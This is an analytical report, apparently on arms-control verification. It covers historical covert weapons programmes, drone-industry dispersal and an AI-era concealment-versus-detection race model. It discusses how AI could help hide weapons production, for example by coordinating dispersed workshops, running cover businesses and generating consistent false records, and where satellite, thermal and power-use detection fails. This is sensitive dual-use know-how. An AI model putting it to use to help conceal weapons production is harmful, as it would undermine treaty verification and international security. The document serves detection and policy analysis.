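Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether military and civilian versions look different, need different production methods, and are deployed differently, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military activity. They judge integration by the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies tend to spread.

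Low distinguishability means a state has to look closely to detect cheating. High integration makes close inspection more dangerous for the host, because inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. When only one of the problems is present, they expect states to find a way around it.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, as rockets did. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their long-range missile forces. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell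 the two apart, and the governments agreed on limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe cite American intelligence reports from the time that attributed the improvement to changes in the rockets, rather than to better satellites, which are the usual explanation.

Early satellites had narrow uses and were fairly easy to identify. But by the late 1970s, armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

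A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can look much like one that enriches it for bombs, but nuclear plants stand apart from most other industry, so states could tolerate inspectors. Warships, by contrast, have many military uses, and commercial shipyards are common, but heavy guns and armour are easy to recognise. The naval powers could therefore agree in Washington in 1922 to limit battleships without inspecting one another's yards.

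Vaynman and Volpe date drones' entry into the dead zone to 2006, when the United States issued its first commercial drone licence. That year, American agencies also turned the military Predator into a civilian surveillance aircraft by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. By 2012, the main international export-control regime for missiles and drones covered only 7% of drone systems.

### Objections to the theory

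Vaynman and Volpe's cases include only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. The omission of factories is the most serious difficulty for anyone looking for hidden ones. In a quick classification of what they excluded, they rate industrial manufacturing, semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put all of them in the dead zone. But they don't count the absence of treaties on these technologies as evidence, because states had little reason to want such treaties.

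The nearest historical test discussed is Germany after the First World War. The Versailles treaty restricted arms manufacture, and Allied inspectors could enter German factories to enforce it. Many of the 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machines specially intended for arms, such as lathes for gun barrels, but many machines could do either job. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. Much of Germany's machinery survived, and inspectors had to keep making surprise visits to check that nobody had converted it. Inspections of a hidden factory today would probably be less intrusive, and if the factory used robots that could switch tasks by loading new software, inspectors could learn even less from examining the machines.

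Politics may explain some of the failures that the theory attributes to technology. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing body to verify it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) accepts that biotechnology is hard to police, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, but notes that the verification talks also failed over ordinary disputes about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe don't deny that such disputes matter, but they treat the convention, the one major agreement to emerge from the dead zone, as support for their theory because states could not verify it properly. That is a reasonable reading, but the theory is hard to disprove if both missing treaties and weak ones count as support for it.

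Researchers also disagree about AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face insurmountable problems, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their two properties to reach a similar conclusion. Part of the difficulty, according to Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), is that AI software runs invisibly and is not made from a standard set of inputs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is much more optimistic. It finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements and, with a serious effort, could check the rules on AI work in data centres within a few years.

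These views conflict less than they seem to, because the pessimists are mainly discussing AI in general, including the software in a weapon, while the optimists are discussing large collections of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing is a good thing to monitor because the most advanced AI needs it and large data centres are easy to notice. Daley adds that such a centre depends on a concentrated supply of chips, but that the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and weapons programmes. An outsider might therefore learn that a data centre exists without learning whether it is used to design commercial products or weapons.

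The same technology can therefore have one input that is easy to find and another that is almost invisible. An analyst will usually learn more by assessing the two properties for each input than for the technology as a whole.

### Six capabilities compared

The table lists ratings for six capabilities and the input likely to reveal the most about each. The ratings for the first four follow Vaynman and Volpe. The ratings for the other two extend their reasoning about manufacturing and computers.

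| Capability | Distinguishability | Integration | Most telling input | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Low | Low | Enrichment or reprocessing equipment | A possible weapons route, often before the plant is running |
| Biological agents | Low | High | Staff with weapons expertise | Possible weapons work, if outsiders learn what they are doing |
| Long-range missiles | High | Low | Large rocket motors and their propellant | Rocket production, usually before deployment |
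| Small drones | Low | High | Military explosives and fuzes | Arming, perhaps shortly before use |
| General-purpose robots | Low | High | Precision gears and bearings | The number of robots, but not what they make |
| AI data centres | Low | High | Advanced AI chips | The amount of computing, but not its purpose |

Fissile material is the best candidate for a search by inputs, even though its distinguishability is low. Few organisations need enrichment equipment, so investigators can look into almost every buyer. In a search based on purchases, low integration matters more than high distinguishability because it limits the number of innocent buyers. Experience with nuclear weapons may therefore make other searches look easier than they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that much of the research on verification concerns nuclear arms control, where the methods are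 especially well developed.

Long-range missiles are also fairly easy to find this way. A builder has to obtain propellant, cast large motors and fire them on test stands, and most of this happens before the missiles are ready to deploy. A civilian space programme can provide cover for some of this work, though less than in the 1960s, because space rockets and missiles have become easier to tell apart.

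Large AI data centres can be found by their chips and power supply. Krejsa and Benich estimate that American companies account for 80% of the world's computing capacity, so a few firms hold much of the relevant information. But a search for huge data centres could miss an AI-run arms industry. Training an advanced model takes an enormous cluster, whereas running one to manage a few dozen workshops might take only a small room of chips or a rented account. Nobody has measured how much computing such an industry would need.

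Nearly everything a small-drone builder buys before the warheads looks civilian. AI chips are unlikely to distinguish military drones from civilian ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that certain drones would probably carry powerful AI chips, and discusses the unsolved problem of showing that a particular drone is not military. But a civilian delivery drone could carry the same chip, and Krejsa and Benich report that Ukrainian developers already use lightweight AI tools that anyone can download free. Outsiders may have no good evidence of a weapon until somebody fits or tests a warhead, or moves the drones to military units.

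General-purpose robots may be recognisable as part of a military industry even later, because they never need to become weapons. Counting their gears and bearings could show that a country has 50,000 more robots than its declared factories use. That would be a good reason to look for the extra robots, but they might be doing civilian work, such as building houses. The first clear evidence of military use would be the weapons they made, or special tools for making them.

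Biological agents are also hard to detect, because the equipment is common and a dangerous quantity can be small, so neither a parts list nor a market total is likely to help. Unless someone reveals the work, outsiders may recognise it only when the builder tests or releases an agent.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states consider restricting behaviour instead of possession. States might, for example, ban certain attacks without trying to count drones. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a government could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A government could act earlier, at the arming stage, but perhaps not much earlier. A builder could store 100,000 finished drones apart from their warheads, then fit the warheads in a few days, while a response might take months.

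## How past programmes were hidden and found, and what AI changes

How much warning searchers get depends partly on how long a programme can stay hidden. Rivals took between a few months and 16 years to discover the eight programmes in this table. The starting dates are approximate because few secret programmes have a clear start.

| Programme | Began | Discovered | Years | What revealed it | In time? |
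|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | 1921 | 1926 | 5 | Press and parliament | Yes, but no effective response followed |
| Germany's dispersed aircraft plants | 1944 | 1944 | Under 1 | Air photographs and intercepted messages | No, many sites stayed hidden |
| Soviet Biopreparat | 1974 | 1989 | 15 | A defector | No |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a lost war | Only because of the war |
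| Khan network's sales | 1987 | 2003 | 16 | Intelligence work and a seized cargo | For Libya, but not for Iran |
| Natanz | 2000 | 2000 | Under 1 | Israeli intelligence | Yes |
| Fordow | 2006 | By 2009 | Up to 3 | Movements in and out of a mountain | Yes |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside | Yes, narrowly |

Half of these programmes stayed hidden for six years or more. An industry that started with one plant and doubled every year would have 64 plants after six years, the number at which power shifted in the earlier drone example. If responding took 12 months, searchers would have to find the industry within five years. At the detection speeds in the table, they would find it too late half the time.

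Programmes that nobody ever discovered are missing from the table, so it probably overstates how well searchers do. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. Other governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s, but South Africa confirmed it only in 1993, after taking the bombs apart. If its president had not disclosed the programme, outsiders might still disagree about how many bombs the country had built.

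### Programmes found late

The Soviet Union created Biopreparat about two years after it signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines, and parts of it did make them. It employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom were turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. Western governments had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

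Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who were already visiting. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, an old method that few analysts expected anyone to use. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared material at Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but they had no right to enter the centre's other buildings. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the safeguards system largely missed both the undeclared sites and the foreign purchases. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War forced it to admit inspectors with much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme within months. This surprise also made analysts readier to believe in 2002, wrongly, that Iraq had restarted the programme.

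The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a secret sales network in which firms in several countries made and shipped parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Its customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. Shabtai Shavit, who led the Israeli intelligence service Mossad until 1996, told ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, that Mossad knew of Khan's travels but did not at first understand his role in Iran's programme. In 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya soon gave up its nuclear project, but by then Iran could make centrifuges itself.

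### Programmes found in time

According to ProPublica's account, which relies largely on unnamed Israeli officials, Mossad discovered in 2000 that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Natanz. It tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which made it public two years later. Iran did not enrich uranium there until 2006, so its rivals had several years to respond. But Iran had begun working on centrifuges in the 1980s, and that research was harder to find than the plant. Counted from the start of that research, discovery took about 15 years, roughly as long as with Biopreparat.

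Iran put its next plant, Fordow, under nearly 300 feet of rock. ProPublica reports that Israeli, American and British intelligence services could track movements in and out of the mountain. President Barack Obama disclosed the plant in 2009, about two years before it started enriching uranium.

Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help and put false walls around it so that it looked like an ordinary building from above. Early in 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside. It bombed the site that September, when American officials believed the reactor was close to operating. Satellites had been passing over the building for six years, but analysts had little reason to pick it out from thousands of others until they saw the photographs.

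### German factories that rivals knew about

The discovery of Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War did little to stop it. The Versailles treaty banned German tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and from about 1921 the German army arranged to develop and test forbidden weapons in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed the arrangement in December 1926, and a former German chancellor denounced it in parliament that month. The inspectors still left Germany a few weeks later. By 1935, Germany felt strong enough to announce that it had an air force. Its rivals had more than eight years of warning but did not respond effectively.

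In the Second World War, the Allies knew that Germany built aircraft, so Germany tried to hide where it built them. After heavy bombing in February 1944, it moved work from a few dozen main plants into several hundred smaller ones, some in tunnels and forests. Output rose from about 25,000 aircraft in 1943 to about 40,000 in 1944, although longer hours and a switch from bombers to smaller fighters explain much of the increase. In the first half of 1944, Allied intelligence estimated Germany's output of single-engined fighters at less than half the real figure.

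Dispersal meant that parts had to travel from site to site, so production suffered badly when bombing disrupted the railways. The Allies also bombed fuel plants, which Germany could not easily disperse, and many of its new aircraft never flew because it lacked fuel and trained pilots. A rival that cannot find every workshop may still be able to find something that all the workshops, or their products, depend on.

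### Ukraine's scattered workshops

Ukraine's drone makers have spread out for the same reason Germany's aircraft makers did. *Game of drones* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, traces part of the industry to volunteers who assembled drones in home workshops when the army was short of money. By 2024, Ukraine was making about 2.2 million drones a year.

Fire Point, which makes long-range attack drones, began work on its main model in late 2022 with about a dozen people. It now claims to make roughly 200 drones a day at more than 50 sites with about 3,700 staff, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site. That is an average of at most 74 people per site. The figures come from the company, which has an interest in looking large.

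Russia's plant at Alabuga, east of Moscow, is in plain sight. According to an analysis cited in УНІАН's *Ціль номер один в Росії наразі не по зубах Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, the complex grew from two buildings in 2021 to about 116, with housing for some 20,000 workers. The report gives output estimates of 170 to 190 drones a day. If both sets of figures are roughly right, scattered production can match the output of a giant complex. Staff numbers are harder to compare because Alabuga also makes some of its own materials.

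Russia knows that Ukraine has a drone industry but often doesn't know where the factories are. NPR's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) reports that the manufacturer Vyriy closely guards the location of its factory, though its chief executive let journalists watch a test flight. Rambler's *Стало известно, как лишить Украину дроновых запасов*, a Russian report, repeats an unverified claim that seven to nine secret underground plants assemble Ukraine's long-range drones. Fire Point's 50 sites may mostly make parts, so both counts could be true, but both could also be propaganda.

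These workshops are good evidence that many small sites can produce weapons in volume, but weaker evidence that they can do so in secret, because Ukraine publicises its total output and its purchases are easy to see. OSW found that Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, and that Polish drone exports to Ukraine more than tripled that year, to €482 million. Anyone running a secret industry of the same size would have to explain such imports.

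### Drones hidden inside Russia and Iran

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, 117 small Ukrainian drones flew out of wooden cabins on lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked bombers on the ground. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says the drones hit 41 aircraft. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that satellite images showed damage to at least 12, and The Kyiv Independent's *'We went to hell and back to achieve this result'* puts the number of heavy bombers destroyed at 13 to 21. Janes, a defence information company, reports that a planned strike on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

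Preparation for Operation Spiderweb took just over 18 months. The SBU's chief, Vasyl Maliuk, told journalists that the people who made the drones did not know what they were for, and that those who made the cabins did not know they would hold drones. The lorry drivers knew nothing about the cargo either, according to DW. Ukrinform's *SBU created logistics company in Chelyabinsk for Operation Spiderweb* reports that the SBU set up a haulage company in the Russian city as cover, and that the company carried ordinary goods.

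Russia's security service, the FSB, missed all this even though the company's premises were about a block from the FSB's regional headquarters. Russian customs officers came closer to discovering it. Stars and Stripes reports that the cabins ran into trouble at the border because they contained solar panels and batteries that Russia had barred, and that the SBU paid bribes to get them through. Most of these details come from Maliuk, who had an interest in making his service look clever.

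Operation Spiderweb concealed a small stock of weapons, not a factory. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that Ukraine smuggled about 150 drones into Russia. At 2024 rates, Ukraine's industry made that many every 36 minutes. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had to fool border guards only a few times, but a hidden factory would have to receive parts every week for years.

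Twelve days later, Israel attacked Iran. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* describes how explosive drones struck radars and communications minutes before more than 200 aircraft arrived. Commandos had reportedly placed the drones inside Iran months earlier. Israeli officials told ProPublica that roughly 70 commandos took part in the first attacks from inside Iran, and that lorry drivers had unknowingly carried in tons of weapon parts.

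Some of the drones may have been made in Iran. The War Zone's *Spike Missiles That Destroyed Air Defenses From Inside Iran Were Remotely Operated* reports that Iran claimed to have found a drone factory near Tehran and a workshop near Isfahan after the attack began. Iran Times describes the factory as a three-storey building with drone-making machinery, and reports that authorities in Mashhad arrested 18 people who allegedly used local workshops as cover. According to TRT Balkan (2025), Iran said it had raided another site in Tehran on 12 July, a month after the first strikes.

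If these claims are true, they describe the closest recent parallel to covert arms production in a rival's cities. But nobody has independently confirmed them, and police under pressure to catch spies may have raided legitimate workshops. A hobby shop, for example, might stock the parts for drones and "micro-aircraft" that the Isfahan police described.

Besides missing a few buildings, Iran was surprised by the attack even though a handful of countries had warned its authorities, according to sources cited in Middle East Eye's *'Eli Cohens inside Iran'*. The New Arab's *How Mossad’s network of agents helped Israel strike inside Iran* (2025) reports that the speaker of Iran's parliament admitted that much of the attack had come from inside the country.

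Israel knew where some Iranian scientists slept, but according to Ynet's *Operation Narnia*, by the spring of 2025 its analysts were no longer confident that they would find out in time if Iran's leader secretly decided to build a bomb. Allison and Herzog explain that this is hard to detect because, although enriching uranium takes large equipment that gives off traces, the uranium can be turned into a weapon in small laboratories.

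### Six kinds of concealment

The builders in these cases relied on small size, dispersion, civilian cover, burial, intermediaries and false records, usually several at once. Capable AI would strengthen some of these methods much more than others.

A small site gives neighbours and satellites less to notice. AI could replace designers, buyers and managers, who are also the people most likely to understand the whole programme, as Pasechnik did. Replacing them would remove some of the witnesses who could reveal the most. But the products would weigh the same however few people made them. Fire Point's main drone carries a 105 kg warhead, so building 200 a day would require 21 tonnes of warheads a day.

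**Dispersion.** Spread over 50 sites, those 21 tonnes come to 420 kg each, which fits in a van. The difficulty is getting 50 sites to work as one factory. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models of uneven quality, partly because so many workshops worked independently. AI may help a covert builder most by coordinating the sites. It could send every site the same design, check the parts by camera and reschedule deliveries when a machine broke.

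More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of 50 sites had a 2% chance of exposure in a year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one being exposed. The damage would then depend on whether that site led to the others. If only the AI held the whole plan, the staff could reveal no more than Spiderweb's drone makers could have. But investigators could still find other sites by following the vans that would have to drive between them.

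**Civilian cover.** Biopreparat made real medicines and the haulage company in Chelyabinsk delivered real goods. This kind of cover is expensive because somebody has to run an actual business. AI could run one cheaply and might make it profitable. AI could also help a government that wants to stay within the law for now. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" to describe a state that builds up its abilities in a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make weapons. With AI, more of that preparation could take place in software, where visitors to the factory wouldn't see it.

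A secret weapons programme is hardest to hide when the weapon needs testing. Simulation can replace some tests, but probably not the most important ones for drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point has gone through seven generations of navigation system since the war began, while Russia jammed its signals. A secret builder with no enemy to practise against might stockpile drones that fail when war starts.

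Digging hides what happens inside a site but draws attention to the site. Russia is moving some drone production at Alabuga underground. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* reports that satellite images show underground facilities covering about 42,000 square metres. Фокус's *Перемещают БпЛА под землю*, which summarises work by the Institute for the Study of War, says Russia began developing the surrounding area in late April 2026. Analysts had spotted the underground works by September.

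AI would do very little to help hide the earth dug out for an underground factory. If the Alabuga halls are five metres high, making room for them underground would mean removing 210,000 cubic metres of earth, or more than 10,000 lorryloads at 20 cubic metres each. Using robots to dig would avoid the risk of workers talking, but it would leave just as much earth to hide.

**Intermediaries.** Khan's customers bought through a chain of firms, each of which could claim not to know where the goods would end up. Running such a chain takes staff who can keep up correspondence, chase late orders and remember which story they told to whom. An AI system could do this for dozens of firms at once. But it could not stop banks, shippers and customs offices from keeping their own records, or create new sellers of a part that only five companies make.

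**False records.** In the 1920s, Germany described its experimental tanks as agricultural tractors. Modern factories produce far more paperwork, and investigators look for contradictions in it, such as wages paid for a shift when the factory used no electricity. AI could write years of invoices, time sheets and repair logs that agree with one another. Auditors who see only the company's own books may therefore lose one of their best ways to detect false records.

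Records kept outside a factory would still contradict its falsified ones. If a factory claims to work only by day but also runs at night, its AI can alter the factory's own files, but the electricity company's meter will show the power use. To change the meter readings as well, the builder would have to bribe someone or break into another organisation's computers, and each intrusion might be discovered. A false inventory also has to match what an inspector counts on the shelves.

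### Traces that AI would add

Using AI would also leave traces that older programmes did not. The builder may need only a few chips or a rented account, but somebody has to buy the chips or open the account.

Communications are harder to do without. If 50 workshops each reported to a central system every hour, they would send 1,200 messages a day, which is a lot for businesses that claim to be unconnected. The builder could instead put a separate copy of the AI at each site, but then the sites would adjust to one another's delays more slowly. Each machine would also hold detailed records that a rival could obtain, and these may be far more complete than a worker's memory.

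Searchers can use AI too. An Israeli officer quoted by Euronews (2025) said it helped Israel sift quickly through huge amounts of data before the attack on Iran. AI could make secret industry easier or harder to find, depending on whether it helps searchers or builders more.

### Allison and Herzog's race model

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest for nuclear weapons. On one side are proliferation-enabling technologies such as AI, 3D printing and computer simulation, which help a state to build a bomb in secret. On the other are detection-enhancing technologies, such as better satellites and software that looks for suspicious trade. Each side has a score, P for the first and D for the second, and the Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the gap between them:

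RAI = P − D

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. A negative index favours the searchers. Allison and Herzog chose these scores, which don't measure anything physical, to express the common view that searchers are well ahead today.

P grows along an S-shaped curve,

P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. The ceiling of 120 stands for limits that no design software can remove, such as the supply of materials. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a shock. The discovery of Iraq's programme, for example, led to wider inspection powers. In the ordinary case, D gains 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. In what Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot," governments invest early and D gains 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years.

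The index then determines the chance of detecting a secret attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.1 means that searchers always have at least a 10% chance, however good the concealment. Searchers detect 98% of attempts when they lead by 10 points, 55% when the sides are level, and 12% when they trail by 10 points. The moonshot also makes this curve steeper by raising the 0.4 to 0.6.

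Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that some state makes a secret attempt about once every 20 years. From this they calculate R, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade. In a second version, more states are tempted to try when the index is high, making attempts up to four times as frequent. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in a decade, which they calculate as 1 − e^(−R).

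| AI progress | Doubling time of P | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with temptation | Moonshot, with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

With ordinary detection, P overtakes D after 6.3 years in the limited case, 4.4 in the disruptive case and 1.1 in the transformative case. The moonshot delays this by almost three years in the disruptive case but by only about four months in the transformative one, where most of the new detection technology arrives after P has overtaken D. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI progresses that fast, governments would gain more from controlling the enabling technology, or from giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, than from better detectors.

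They present the model as a way to think about the problem, and their interactive version, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), carries a note that it is not a forecast. This caution is needed because the results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check yet. For instance, the risk in the limited case is near zero partly because of the ten-year limit. By the model's equations, P would overtake even the moonshot about four months after the decade ended.

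The growth rates are more doubtful still. The seven-month figure comes from how fast some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025, but an AI system that can handle tasks twice as long does not make it twice as easy to dig out a mountain in secret. If AI mainly helps with staff, coordination and paperwork, P should grow more slowly than AI itself and stop at a lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 50 instead of 120, P would never overtake D at any growth rate. Allison and Herzog tested a higher ceiling, of 140, and found that it raised the transformative risk by about 15%, but it matters more whether the true ceiling is above or below the searchers' score.

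D may also be too pessimistic. Commercial satellite companies improve their images every few years without waiting for a crisis, so detection could improve steadily instead of only in occasional steps. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that daily commercial imagery has spread, but argue that verification agencies are slow to adopt new tools. That is true of the IAEA, but less clearly true of the intelligence services that found Natanz and Fordow.

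The assumed rate of attempts is based partly on how many secret programmes have been discovered. Allison and Herzog count four clear secret nuclear efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024, or two excluding those that began before 1991. Two in 34 years is about 0.06 a year, close to the 0.05 they assume. But this count misses programmes that nobody found. If searchers found only half of all programmes, the true rate and R would both be twice as high.

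Allison and Herzog appear to overstate the effect of raising the 10% floor to 15%. They write that this would halve the risk when AI advances very fast, but in their equation it lowers the maximum share of undetected attempts from 90% to 85%, which would reduce the risk by about 6%. Their separate finding that cutting the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by about a quarter does fit the equation.

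Some researchers doubt that new technology helps secret programmes much. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit emerging technologies into nuclear projects, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because people everywhere already use it for ordinary work, and they point to the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of Ukraine's military drone effort. Their answer is convincing for drones, since the founders of the drone maker Fire Point were a film location scout, an IT entrepreneur and the owner of a concrete business. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons, which no group of hobbyists has come close to building.

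The model would need two changes to describe a hidden drone or robot industry. First, it would need the growth rule and the response lag, because it covers whether searchers detect an attempt but not how large the programme has grown by then. Second, it would need different starting scores, because much of the searchers' 30-point lead comes from the difficulty of making nuclear material unnoticed, and small drones have no ingredient as hard to make or as easy to recognise. If searchers for drone plants started level with the builders, their chance of detection under the equation would be 55% on the first day, and that chance would then fall unless their methods improved as fast as the builders' did.

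## Searching from outside with images, heat, power use and chemical traces

Rivals who cannot enter a country can photograph its buildings from space, measure the heat they give off, and test air and water that cross the border. These methods work best on sites that are large or already under suspicion. Military production spread across dozens of small workshops would be much harder to detect.

### Optical and radar images

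Optical satellites take photographs in sunlight. The detail in these photographs depends mainly on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. In free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, a pixel is ten metres wide, so a workshop of 2,000 square metres fills about 20 pixels and a lorry fills less than half of one. With 50-centimetre pixels, the same lorry is about 30 pixels long.

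The table gives approximate figures for instruments whose images the public can obtain. Military satellites are probably better, but governments keep their performance secret.

| Instrument | Pixel width or resolution | How often it sees a place |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | Every 5 days |
| Commercial optical, wide coverage | 3–4 m | Almost daily |
| Commercial optical, detailed | 30–50 cm | Daily or better, where a customer orders it |
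| Sentinel-1, radar | 5 by 20 m | Every 6–12 days |
| Commercial radar | 25–50 cm | Daily or better, where a customer orders it |
| Landsat 8 and 9, thermal | 100 m | Every 8 days |
| HotSat-2, thermal | 3.5 m | Where a customer orders it |
| VIIRS, night lights | 750 m | Nightly |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder, Khazna, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which had permission for 15.

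In both cases the observers knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even a very large hall can look like any other big building. Images are better for following construction, when the ground changes from month to month and the layout is visible before the roof goes on. But if a builder moves into an existing warehouse, there is no construction that a satellite could see.

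Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for governments. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one survey of 100,000 square kilometres of built-up land would cost at least $1.5 million. A large state could afford that every week, but it would still have to work out what the buildings were for.

Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Metal and upright walls return strong echoes, which makes new buildings stand out when a computer compares images from different dates. The Financial Times used this method in 2025 to measure the growth of Europe's arms industry. Mezha's *Europe triples defense factory expansion* reports that the newspaper analysed more than 1,000 Sentinel-1 images of 150 sites. The area under development rose from 790,000 square metres in 2020–21 to 2.8 million in 2024–25.

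According to Euromaidan Press's *FT: European defense plant space tripled since 2021*, about a third of the sites showed building work. If about 50 sites account for all 2.8 million square metres, each changed by an average of 56,000 square metres, 28 times the size of the workshop in the example above. The journalists also started with a list of sites, which Kyiv Independent's *European defense plants growing three times faster since Russia's full-scale invasion* describes as associated with ammunition and missile production. The analysis is good evidence that radar can measure the growth of known arms plants, but not that it can find unknown ones.

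### Heat and night lights

Thermal sensors record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. On a Landsat image, one thermal pixel covers 10,000 square metres. If the roof of the 2,000-square-metre workshop is 10°C warmer than its surroundings, it raises the pixel's average by only 2°C, and a dark car park can have the same effect on a sunny day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has much smaller pixels, so the same roof would fill about 160 of them. The satellite could show which parts of a roof are warm, but insulation would weaken the signal, and a bakery might look the same.

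Satellites can track warm water from very large heat sources over long distances. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a study that tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear power station up to 100 km from its outlet. The station has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts (MW) and releases the water at the surface.

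A smaller source can disappear into moving water. If a site releases heat at a rate P into a current of width w, depth d and speed v, the water warms by

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4 million joules. Teague and colleagues apply this to an underwater data centre that gives off 200 MW into a current 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. Any current faster than 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming below 0.3°C, which natural variation would hide, and most coastal currents are faster than that. In a calm lake, they calculate that a 150 MW site could warm the water by between 0.7°C and 2.4°C, enough for a satellite to have a chance of noticing. A workshop that used 200 kilowatts (kW) would warm the same lake by a few thousandths of a degree at most.

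Wasil, Reed and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They call it particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because heat from computer chips is difficult to mask. But they also list ways to mask it, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Night-light sensors are sensitive but coarse. They show the gas flares of North Dakota's Bakken oil field as a patch as big as a city, in a region where few people live. A 2,000-square-metre workshop covers less than half a percent of one VIIRS pixel, so any light from it would merge with the light of street lamps. The workshop might also emit no light, because robots can work in the dark.

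### Electricity records

A meter records how much power a building uses and when, regardless of what is on the roof. In 1992, American federal agents who suspected an Oregon man of growing cannabis at home obtained his electricity records and found his consumption unusually high. They then pointed a thermal camera at the house, saw that part of it was hot, got a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the agents had needed a warrant to use the thermal camera on a home, so even a state searching its own territory may face legal limits on these methods.

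Automation could make a hidden factory's power use more unusual, but many ordinary sites would still look similar. A factory with human workers uses more electricity by day than at night, while robots that never stop would draw about the same amount day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, an analysis of how to enforce AI agreements, point out that data centres, telephone exchanges, cold stores and many chemical plants also have this flat pattern. Fifty robot arms that drew 2 kW each would use 100 kW, about as much as a mid-sized commercial building with refrigeration, and the United States has millions of commercial customers of that general size.

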